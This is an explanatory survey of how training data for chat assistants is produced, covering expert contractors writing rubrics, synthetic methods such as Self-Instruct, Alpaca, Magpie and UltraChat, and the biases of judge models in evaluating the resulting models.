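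In this design, different people could write the questions and the answers, so a follow-up could be a real reaction to someone else's words. The project also gave researchers outside the large companies a set of human conversations to train on. Anyone could contribute, but the contributors were not a cross-section of the public. In the project's survey of them, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26. English and Spanish made up about 70 percent of the messages, and a few very active people wrote a disproportionate share.

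### From writing answers to defining good ones

By 2026, expert-written training data had become a large business. The best-known new supplier is Mercor, which began in 2023 as an automated agency for hiring software engineers overseas. Dzieza and Field (2025) report in *Feeding the machine*, written for The Verge, that Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers in early 2024. By October 2025, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its competitor Handshake, originally a job site for graduates, now earns from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year.

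The fullest account of the work is Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote requests someone might send to a chatbot, the ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours.

The checklist is called a rubric. A rubric for a letter ending a lease might add points for stating the correct notice period and subtract points for inventing a penalty. Some workers write rubrics, some check them, and others use the finished rubrics to grade a model's answers or to write the ideal answer, called the "golden output". Some also write out every step that led to this answer, in the voice of a chatbot reasoning to itself.

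Dzieza attributes the change to the limits of the older method. Training on people's general ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works, which lets a model improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write a rubric that serves as one. A judge model can also apply a rubric to any number of the model's attempts, while an example answer gives the model only one text to imitate.

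InstructGPT's contractors also judged answers, but they used one set of criteria that the researchers had written for all requests. On the newer projects, experts write separate criteria for each request, so they have more say in what counts as a good answer. The older arrangement still exists. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay for Wired, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes grading conversations from 1 to 5 according to a "bible" that set out how the assistant should respond.

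Experts still write ideal answers, but they now also have to find tasks that are hard enough. Some projects accept only "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails. For others, Dzieza reports, teams of professionals spend days acting out an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering whether to build data centres. They produce a hundred or more documents, including meeting notes and financial forecasts, and another team then searches them for tasks that the model fails.

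### What expert data costs

Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. For specialists, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 an hour and above, and Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions hundreds of dollars in some cases. At $50 an hour and three hours per example, a set of 13,000 examples, about the size of InstructGPT's, would cost nearly $2 million in wages alone.

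Rates vary widely between suppliers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of public advertisements by the job site AITraining.jobs, compared the rates platforms offered US residents in early December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, the typical rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Workers don't always keep the advertised rate. According to Dzieza, thousands of people tagging videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour lost that project and were then offered the same job at $16.

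Most of Dzieza's interviewees at Mercor described rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. In OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors, 17 of 19 agreed that their pay was fair. Neither group is representative, but the relationship between writers and researchers has changed. OpenAI's contractors could ask questions of the people training the model. Mercor's workers usually know the developer only as "the client", and if they find out who it is, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues. Outsiders therefore know much less about who shapes today's assistants, and under what instructions, than about who shaped InstructGPT.

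### Human data written by chatbots

People paid to write answers may now use a chatbot to write them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They hired 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. To detect chatbot use, they recorded keystrokes, which reveal pasted text, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots summarise quickly and well, so the figure may not apply to other tasks. But the estimate came only about half a year after ChatGPT's release.

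The companies that sell expert data forbid their workers to use AI, since customers are paying for human knowledge. Mercor requires its workers to install software that tracks what they do on their computers, partly to catch cheating. Even so, staff at data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep machine-written text out.

Tight deadlines make it harder to write without a chatbot's help. One retail expert's job was to write requests for business dashboards that a model could not fulfil. Her managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail at it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

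## How did models come to write instructions and answers for other models?

Workers paid for human-written data have to hide their use of chatbots, but researchers have openly trained models on machine-written examples since 2022. They first had a model expand a small set of human-written tasks, then trained cheap models on answers from better ones. Large developers followed as their own models' answers became nearly as good as those they paid people to write.

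### Growing a pool of tasks from 175 seeds

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They had GPT-3, a plain base model, write the rest of the dataset in a loop:

1. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues with new instructions.
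2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction according to whether it has a small set of possible answers, as sorting reviews into good and bad does.
3. GPT-3 writes an example of the task. Normally it writes the input first and then the answer. If the possible answers are few, it writes the answer first and then an input to match.
4. The program discards faulty examples and near-duplicates, and adds the remaining tasks to the pool for the next round.

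The reversed order in step 3 keeps one answer from dominating the data. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a correct sentence, so almost every answer would have been "no error".

To find near-duplicates, the program uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has ℓ words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2ℓ/(m + n). A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. If the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", the program rejects "Write a poem about the moon", which scores 10/12, or 0.83. It would accept "Compose some verses on the ocean", which scores 0.17, even though that asks for nearly the same thing.

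The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 research tasks that were new to it. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

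GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned new facts from its own text. Before training on it, the model usually responded to these tasks with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. Even the wrong answers in the data mostly had the right format, so the model could still learn from them to attempt the task and then stop.

On a test of everyday requests, the benefit of more data almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, but better answers still helped. Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a newer InstructGPT model, answer the same instructions again, and GPT-3 did 10 percent better when they trained it on those answers. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs.

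### Alpaca's one-cent examples

Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford applied the idea in *Alpaca*. They used the same 175 seed tasks and a simpler version of the loop, but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model, on this data.

The teacher's 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or about one cent each. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Paying experts to write a quarter as many examples could cost nearly $2 million.

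Five of the researchers then did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. That is a striking result for so small a model, but the judges had built it, and the test covered only single requests. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more readily than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. Later work found that models trained this way copy their teacher's style more than its knowledge.

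### Real people's questions, ChatGPT's answers

Alpaca's data had no follow-up questions. *Vicuna* (2023), by a group of university researchers called LMSYS, describes a model trained on about 70,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. People wrote the questions and follow-ups for their own purposes, and only the answers were synthetic. The team calculated the loss only on the answers. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

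The announcement became known for its claim that Vicuna reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. The claim was based on a test in which GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions it had generated itself, and Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific". The scoring was generous, since even plain LLaMA, which had not been trained as an assistant, got about three quarters of ChatGPT's total.

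*Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that users tend to share chats they are pleased with, which raises the quality of the data. But shared chats may also contain sensitive personal information, and the users may own the copyright in what they typed and possibly in the answers. The Vicuna team did not plan to release its dataset.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), addresses the difficulty of the requests. Most requests in the ShareGPT conversations the team examined were easy or moderate. *WizardLM* suggested that this was because few human writers are experts and writing hard questions is tiring.

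The method starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them. For each one, the program picks one of six operations at random. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as a table or code. For example, "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup" might become "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup for six people, one of whom can't eat onions". When ChatGPT adds a constraint, the prompt limits the addition to 10 to 20 words so that difficulty rises gradually. The sixth operation produces a new, rarer request on a related subject. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, which ChatGPT also answered.

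The program discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing. It also discards one if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, because such an answer often means the instruction was too difficult. ChatGPT also usually declined harmful requests with a short apology, so this rule probably removed many refusals too.

To compare its data with ShareGPT's, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of its own examples. Ten annotators preferred the resulting model to Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test, which it had designed to include more hard questions, but by only 3.8 points on Vicuna's test. Harder instructions therefore seem to help mainly with harder requests, and the evidence that they are better than human-written ones in general is weak.

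### One model or two for both sides

A model can also write a whole conversation. For *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues used a template to prompt ChatGPT to write a transcript of a human and an AI discussing a question from Quora or Stack Overflow. They obtained 111,500 conversations this way for about $100.

In one example, the seed question is about a faulty Google Play account. The simulated user asks how to clear the app's cache, whether that will delete anything, and what to do if it doesn't work. Each question follows neatly from the last answer, whereas a real user might have misread the instructions or tried something else first.

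Answers in these single-pass transcripts were short. The team later had ChatGPT write each of the assistant's replies separately, which made the turns in the Quora conversations about four times as long on average. This method costs more because every request has to include the conversation so far.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) used two instances of ChatGPT's model and gave each a role. For example, one might play a stock trader who instructs the other, a Python programmer, to build a trading program. The model generated 50 roles for the user, 50 for the assistant and 10 tasks for each pair, which makes 25,000 conversations. UltraChat, a larger dataset, also uses separate model instances for the user and the assistant.

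Keeping the two roles separate was difficult. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions and the user followed them. At other times the assistant repeated the instruction, or wrote that it would do the work but never did. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly, even after writing that they were stuck.

The researchers therefore told both instances never to swap roles, and told the simulated user to give instructions and not ask questions. They ended a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction, when the user gave none for three rounds, or when it reached 40 messages. These rules made the transcripts usable but excluded much of what people do in a conversation.

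### Drawing the user's message out of an assistant

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used neither seeds nor roles in *Magpie*. They gave Llama 3 Instruct, an assistant from Meta, only the part of the chat template that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a user's message, because that is what usually follows the marker. When the message ended, the program added the marker for the assistant's turn, and the same model wrote an answer. The team collected 4 million pairs from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

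It's surprising that this works, because developers usually mask the user's messages in training. The team hypothesizes that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions anyway. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data might also contribute. The method is less reliable after the first exchange. The models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user, so the team had to add an instruction. Qwen3.5 models had similar trouble with follow-up messages.

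Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter base model did better when trained on *Magpie* data than on the other public datasets in the comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers, the *Magpie*-trained model even beat Meta's own assistant of the same size, which had been through SFT on more than 10 million examples and preference training. But the *Magpie* answers came from models that had already had all that training, so the *Magpie*-trained model got much of the benefit indirectly.

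In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead used human-written web documents as the answers. Their model wrote an instruction that each document could answer, then selected the best pairs. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the model that resulted after two rounds beat all other LLaMA-based models that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

### Why large developers changed over

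Even companies that could afford human writers began to use fewer of them, so price was not the only reason. Meta initially chose to pay for human writing. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta set aside millions of examples from outside collections because a smaller number of careful human-written ones gave notably better results. Meta stopped collecting the human-written examples after 27,540.

The team then compared the human answers in 180 examples with those of the model it had trained on such data. It found that the model's answers were "often competitive with SFT data handwritten by human annotators". The check was informal and the sample small, and the report does not say how often the model's answers were as good. Still, because of this result, Meta spent more of its annotation budget on comparisons between answers and collected more than 1.4 million of them.

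Comparisons make it possible to train on answers that are better than the model's average. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the method, called rejection sampling. People write the prompts, and for each one the latest model typically writes 10 to 30 answers. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons, picks the best one for SFT. Suppose the model writes an excellent answer one time in five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K is excellent is

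1 − (1 − 0.2)^K

which is 89 percent for 10 attempts and 99.9 percent for 30. Training on the chosen answers makes excellent ones more common, and the improved model then writes the next round of data.

All this depends on the reward model scoring the best answer highest. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 80.7 percent of pairs when they thought one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent, little better than chance, when they saw almost no difference. It could therefore pick out a clearly better answer fairly well, but its choices among good answers largely reflected noise or its own biases.

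*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists cost, scale and privacy as the main advantages of synthetic data. It also warns that such data may lack depth and pass on the teacher model's errors and biases, and it recommends mixing in human data. NVIDIA made the approach easier to copy by describing its process for generating synthetic data in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) and releasing the reward model along with the assistant model.

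### What people still supply in 2026

According to Yang and colleagues, models wrote nearly all the answers in the training data for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which NVIDIA released in 2026. These were open models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the chat answers. Two copies of it, one playing the user and the other the assistant, also wrote about 700,000 longer conversations. The copy playing the user could end the conversation at any point, which prevented the repetition that had been a problem in *CAMEL*.

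People mainly contributed questions to this dataset. Another 4.6 million chat examples came from the data for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, and their prompts came from collections of real conversations with chatbots. Vicuna was trained on the chatbots' original answers in such conversations, but NVIDIA kept only the users' requests and had newer models answer them.

The programming problems came from competition websites. The team had the teacher model write 4.2 million worked solutions to about 165,000 of them, around 25 for each problem. When a problem came with tests, the team kept only the solutions whose code passed, so no person had to check them. Without tests, it generally kept the longer pieces of reasoning, assuming they were more thorough. Length is a much weaker check than tests, since a long argument can still be wrong.

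Some developers now train their own teacher models. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies, describes seven specialist versions of a single model. The company trained six with reinforcement learning and one, for software engineering, with SFT, then distilled all seven into one general model. People contribute to this process more by devising the tasks and tests on which the specialists train than by writing answers.

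### Training on a rival's outputs

Alpaca made it obvious that a company may spend a great deal on an assistant and still give every paying user text that could train a competitor. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI, saw the low price and the source of the data as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

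OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues cited this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic use. They defended publishing by arguing that academics had no open model of comparable ability on which to study problems such as false information and stereotypes, and that releasing the data would let them run controlled experiments.

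Vicuna's case was less clear because its developers had collected the answers from ShareGPT, a public website, rather than generating them. OpenAI's terms, ShareGPT's privacy rules and the users' possible copyright were all relevant to these conversations. The Vicuna team limited its online demo to non-commercial use and asked people to report possible violations.

Unauthorised distillation is also hard to prove from a model's behaviour. A model that names another company as its developer may have been trained on that company's outputs, but Mellum 2's unexplained tendency to name Google shows that this is weak evidence.

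Developers can avoid some of these disputes by choosing an open model whose licence permits its use as a teacher. But a company that publishes a model's weights also gives up some control over its private training data. *Magpie* obtained millions of instructions similar to Meta's private ones using only Meta's model and the opening of its chat template.

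## How does UltraChat make one model play the user and another the assistant?

UltraChat is a collection of nearly 1.5 million English conversations that researchers at Tsinghua University published in 2023. One instance of ChatGPT's model followed a prompt to act as the user, another answered as the assistant, and a program passed the messages between them.

### The conversation loop

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, set out to cover the full range of things that people ask of an assistant. To protect privacy, they used no messages from real users. Their program builds each conversation as follows:

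1. It takes an opening line, which is a first question or request prepared in advance.
2. The assistant instance receives the conversation so far and writes an answer.
3. The user instance receives the same conversation, together with a prompt about how to behave as a user, and writes the next message.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the conversation has between three and seven rounds. A round is one user message and one answer.
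5. When the conversations are complete, a filter removes unsuitable material.

If u_t is the user's message in round t and a_t the answer, the two instances work like this:

a_t ~ p( · | u_1, a_1, …, u_t )

u_{t+1} ~ p( · | c, u_1, a_1, …, u_t, a_t )

The sign ~ means the model draws a message from the probabilities on the right. Both lines contain the same p, because both instances run the same model. The main difference is c, the prompt that describes the user.

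Baize's developers used the simpler method of having ChatGPT write a whole transcript at once. Ding and colleagues considered such transcripts satisfactory but less informative. They think this is because training on human feedback improved ChatGPT's replies to users but does not help when it writes a transcript.

The UltraChat paper includes one conversation generated in a single pass and one generated by two model instances, both starting with a question about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the single-pass conversation, the answer is a short paragraph, and the user then asks how much coffee counts as moderate. With two instances, the answer lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips. The user replies that they love their morning coffee but sometimes feel jittery, and asks what to do about it.

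The second user is more lifelike, but the longer answers aren't obviously better. One tip is to add cinnamon instead of sugar, and the advice not to drink coffee on an empty stomach appears in both answers.

### Where the opening lines come from

The opening line determines a conversation's topic, so the variety of the dataset depends largely on its opening lines. Ding and colleagues divided these lines into three sectors: questions about the world, creation and writing, and help with existing text.

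For questions about the world, ChatGPT first listed 30 topics, such as food and drink, money and finance, and philosophy and ethics. It then produced subtopics and questions in stages:

| Stage | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 30 | 30 |
| Subtopics (30 to 50 for each topic) | 900 | 1,500 |
| First questions (10 for each subtopic) | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Further questions (10 for each first question) | 90,000 | 150,000 |
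| All questions | 99,000 | 165,000 |

The list of topics has some overlaps. It includes both "Travel and adventure" and "Travel and culture exchange", for example, and technology appears twice.

The same sector also has questions about particular people, places and things. The team took the 10,000 entries in the public database Wikidata that occur most often in Wikipedia articles. For each one, ChatGPT wrote 5 general questions, "followed by 10 more specific questions and 20 extended questions". That makes 350,000 questions if the 10 and 20 are for each entry, or 1.55 million if they are for each general question. Either way, these questions make up at least two thirds of the pool from which the team filtered and sampled about 500,000 opening lines.

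The creation sector covers 20 types of text, including stories, emails, legal documents, recipes and computer code. ChatGPT wrote instructions for each type, then made about 80 percent of them more detailed. The team gives no total for this sector, but the size of the whole dataset suggests it is somewhat under half a million.

For conversations asking for help with existing text, the program took passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and sorted them into the same 20 types by keywords in their web addresses. ChatGPT then wrote five instructions for each passage, such as a request to summarise or translate it. The program used one of seven templates to combine the passage and an instruction into an opening line.

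In their May 2023 preprint, Ding and colleagues reported 10,000 passages for this sector, with five instructions each and a total of 500,000 opening lines. But 10,000 times five is 50,000. The version published that December gives 100,000 passages, which fits the total, so the preprint's 10,000 was most likely a misprint.

### When the user starts to act like an assistant

When the model playing the user received only the conversation so far, it tended to start behaving like an assistant. The preprint calls this "role exchange", and the published version calls it "role confounding". For example, after the assistant recommends drinking less coffee, the simulated user might add that green tea is a good alternative and offer to explain why, rather than respond like someone seeking advice.

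The likely cause is ChatGPT's own training to reply helpfully, perhaps with the users' messages masked. *CAMEL*'s pairs of models had the same trouble.

Ding and colleagues used several remedies. They prompted the user instance to adopt various personalities. In the creation sector, they kept reminding it that the purpose was to produce and refine a piece of writing. For questions about the world, they asked it for concise, meaningful messages that took account of the earlier conversation. A final filter removed excessive politeness, such as "Thank you" and the "You're welcome" that followed. The team does not report how often role exchange occurred before or after these changes, so the paper does not show which remedy helped most.

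More guidance may have made the conversations less natural. Pairs of trained annotators scored 500 of them, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each quality. Coherence, or how logically the conversation flows, averaged 0.996 for questions about the world, where the prompts gave the least guidance, 0.982 for creation and 0.964 for help with existing text. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between control and naturalness. But the sectors also involve different tasks, and only 100 of the scored conversations came from each of the two lower-scoring sectors, so something else could explain the difference.

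The existing-text sector also scored lowest for helpfulness, at 0.893. The simulated user often asked for information missing from the passage, and the assistant could only say it couldn't answer. Honesty scores were very high in all three sectors, but annotators could skip conversations that required expert knowledge or were hard to check, where unnoticed errors are most likely. The two annotators' agreement was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.358, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

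### Size, length and variety

The finished dataset has 1,468,352 conversations, with an average of 3.8 rounds and 1,467 tokens. Baize's conversations averaged 294 tokens.

Ding and colleagues measured variety of vocabulary with a score called MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words a text can run before repetition pushes the share of different words below a set level. UltraChat had the highest score in the comparison at 74.3, ahead of Baize at 67.1 and Alpaca at 42.8. The team calculated the score separately for each message, so a dataset could score well even if thousands of its messages resembled one another.

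The measure of topic variety represents 10,000 conversations as numbers and averages the similarity of each pair, so a lower score means more variety. UltraChat scored 0.702, second to GPT4All, another dataset of answers from ChatGPT's model, which scored 0.692. Alpaca scored 0.727, so the differences are fairly small.

ChatGPT scored both UltraChat and Baize 9.06 out of 10 for coherence. These high scores are weak evidence because ChatGPT also generated both datasets.

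### A narrow win over Vicuna

The team fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on UltraChat, calculating the loss only on the assistant's answers. The resulting model is called UltraLLaMA in the preprint and UltraLM in the published version. Its scores are now only of historical interest, but they illustrate problems that still affect tests of this kind.

In the preprint, ChatGPT scored answers from 1 to 10. The test combined the questions Vicuna's developers had used with 300 new ones from GPT-4. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02 (spread 0.95) and Vicuna 8.96 (spread 0.72). Ding and colleagues reported that their model beat all the open models "by a significant margin".

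For Vicuna, the numbers don't support that. If the spreads are standard deviations over about 380 questions, and the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( (0.95² + 0.72²) / 380 ) ≈ 0.06

The gap is also 0.06. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because both models answered the same questions, but it requires the individual scores.

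In a test without a judge model, both models got 54 percent right. The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the models had to mark possible answers as true or false.

The published version used GPT-4 as the judge and added WizardLM to the comparison. UltraLM scored 9.00, WizardLM 8.95 and Vicuna 8.78. By the same calculation, UltraLM's lead over Vicuna is about two standard errors, which is better evidence than before, but its lead over WizardLM is only half a standard error.

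GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers. UltraLM won 39 percent of its comparisons with Vicuna and lost 31 percent. Against WizardLM, it won 51 percent and lost 22 percent. WizardLM therefore did worse than Vicuna in these comparisons, although it did better when GPT-4 scored each answer alone. At least one of the two methods must be unreliable for differences this small.

On four multiple-choice tests, which are scored without a judge, UltraLM averaged 60.95, WizardLM 60.19, Vicuna 58.83 and the original LLaMA 55.98. Fine-tuning on UltraChat clearly produced a competitive model for its time, but the claim that it was the best open model of its size is much less certain.

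### How judge models go wrong

Asking more questions would reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but not the systematic biases of judge models.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Ding and colleagues noticed that the order of the answers significantly affected ChatGPT's verdicts, so they randomised the order for each question. This prevents either model from consistently getting the better position, although individual verdicts remain unreliable. A stricter method is to judge each pair in both orders and see whether the verdict changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judge models that can also process images this way and found that some were still sensitive to order.

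Judges can also favour longer answers, a tendency known as verbosity bias. UltraLM's tests provide an example. The team usually used a system prompt to tell the model to give informative, detailed and polite answers. When asked who painted the Mona Lisa, UltraLM answered in one sentence without the prompt, but added the dates, the sitter's name and the museum with it. GPT-4 preferred the answers written with the prompt 49 percent of the time and those written without it 19 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. On the questions of common sense and world knowledge, UltraLM had made only one error without the prompt, so the prompt could hardly improve accuracy there.

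A judge that rewarded detail was partly following its instructions, because the rating criteria in the printed prompt are "quality, helpfulness, level of details" and harmlessness. Correctness is not among them, although the team wrote that its evaluation prompt put correctness ahead of informativeness.

Length is harder to correct for than order, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer in at least 88 percent of cases. Most also preferred longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer concise ones. Because the bias depends on the judge, a test with a single judge partly measures that judge's preference.

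A third bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text over other models'. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. It is also hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text highly because the text really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

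UltraLLaMA's case differs slightly because ChatGPT judged a student's answers instead of its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against one another.

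The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For a pair of students, it compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with that student's average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 percent and its relative advantage is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' relative advantages.

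With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score was 23.6 percent for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for those of Llama and Gemini, and about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second base model, Qwen2.5 14B. Every clear case involved Gemini, so the effect is large for some pairs of models but not universal.

When asked to identify their own students' text, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82 percent of the time, so the text did contain traces of the teacher. Style and format seem to be important traces. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, one pair's leakage score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the format instead reduced it to 9.8 percent.

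These results suggest that ChatGPT probably scored UltraLLaMA too high. But Vicuna had also learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the results don't show that the bias favoured UltraLLaMA over Vicuna. The comparison with models trained on human writing is more doubtful. OpenAssistant's model, for example, which also started from a different base model, scored 8.47 in the preprint. Its lower score could reflect human-written data, a weaker base model or the judge's preference for ChatGPT's style.

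Switching to GPT-4 in the published version should have helped somewhat. When Li and colleagues used judges from the same family as the teachers but a different generation, the leakage score fell to 2.8 percent. They could also reduce the bias by adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples. Neither measure replaces human judges, especially for subjective questions, where leakage was generally worse than in mathematics.

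### UltraChat 200k and Zephyr

UltraChat had more influence through a smaller version that a Hugging Face team made later in 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a good chat model without any human annotation. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on all of UltraChat.

The resulting model often used capital letters incorrectly. It also began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. One of UltraLM's published sample answers opens with a similar disclaimer, although the question was how to tell whether someone is genuinely interested in a conversation. ChatGPT used such phrases often, and both models learned to imitate them whether or not they made sense.

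Tunstall and colleagues corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5 percent of the dataset, and filtered out the disclaimers and other unhelpful answers. The resulting dataset, UltraChat 200k, has about 200,000 conversations, less than a seventh of the original number.

They then used preference training with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a random one of the other three.

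To find out what each stage contributed, they trained several versions of the model. In MT-Bench, shown in the table below, GPT-4 rates the model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
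| SFT on UltraChat 200k | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat 200k, then one pass of preference training | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Zephyr (three passes of preference training) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without training on UltraChat, the model answered the question and then kept writing role markers for further turns, because it had not learned to use the chat template. The synthetic conversations therefore taught it when to stop as well as how to answer. Preference training improved the MT-Bench score further, but its first pass made almost no difference on AlpacaEval.

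Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat 70B, which scored 6.86, was ten times Zephyr's size and had been trained by Meta with a lot of human feedback. The result was impressive in 2023, but GPT-4 had both scored the preference data and judged the tests. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. The bias may be smaller for Zephyr than for UltraLLaMA. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training on a teacher's choices between answers produced a leakage score of only 5.2 percent, against 23.6 percent for training on the teacher's answers directly.

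Zephyr was still much weaker than commercial models in mathematics and programming. UltraChat was probably one reason, because its creators had not deliberately included mathematics problems. In one hand-picked example, a company spends $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The version trained on UltraChat alone gave the total as $16,000. After preference training, the model correctly answered $12,000.

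### A Dutch version with nine kinds of user

UltraChat's prompts asked for various user personalities, but the paper does not list them. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (Vanroy, 2024) describes a Dutch version of UltraChat 200k with detailed user personas. For each English conversation, a program picked one of nine personas at random. GPT-4 then translated the first message into Dutch, rewrote it in the persona's manner and continued the conversation.

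An average user with no special needs had a probability of 44 percent. Experts and generalists had 15 percent each. Users who wanted very brief answers and users who wanted very detailed ones had 10 percent each. A critical user who is hard to convince had 3 percent. Language learners, children aged 6 to 12 and jokers had 1 percent each. The training set has 192,598 conversations, so roughly 1,900 are with a child and more than 80,000 are with an average user.

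This dataset re-creates UltraChat, but instead of using two separate instances, a single prompt has GPT-4 write the entire conversation and label both speakers, as Baize did with ChatGPT. This avoids the need to keep a separate user instance in its role, but GPT-4 also has the persona description in its prompt when it writes the assistant's answers, so it could adapt an answer to a child before the user has given any sign of being one. In UltraChat, the assistant instance had to rely on the user's messages.

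Vanroy also removed some of the habits that had caused trouble in the English data by filtering out any conversation with a phrase like "As an AI model", a mention of ChatGPT or an apology.

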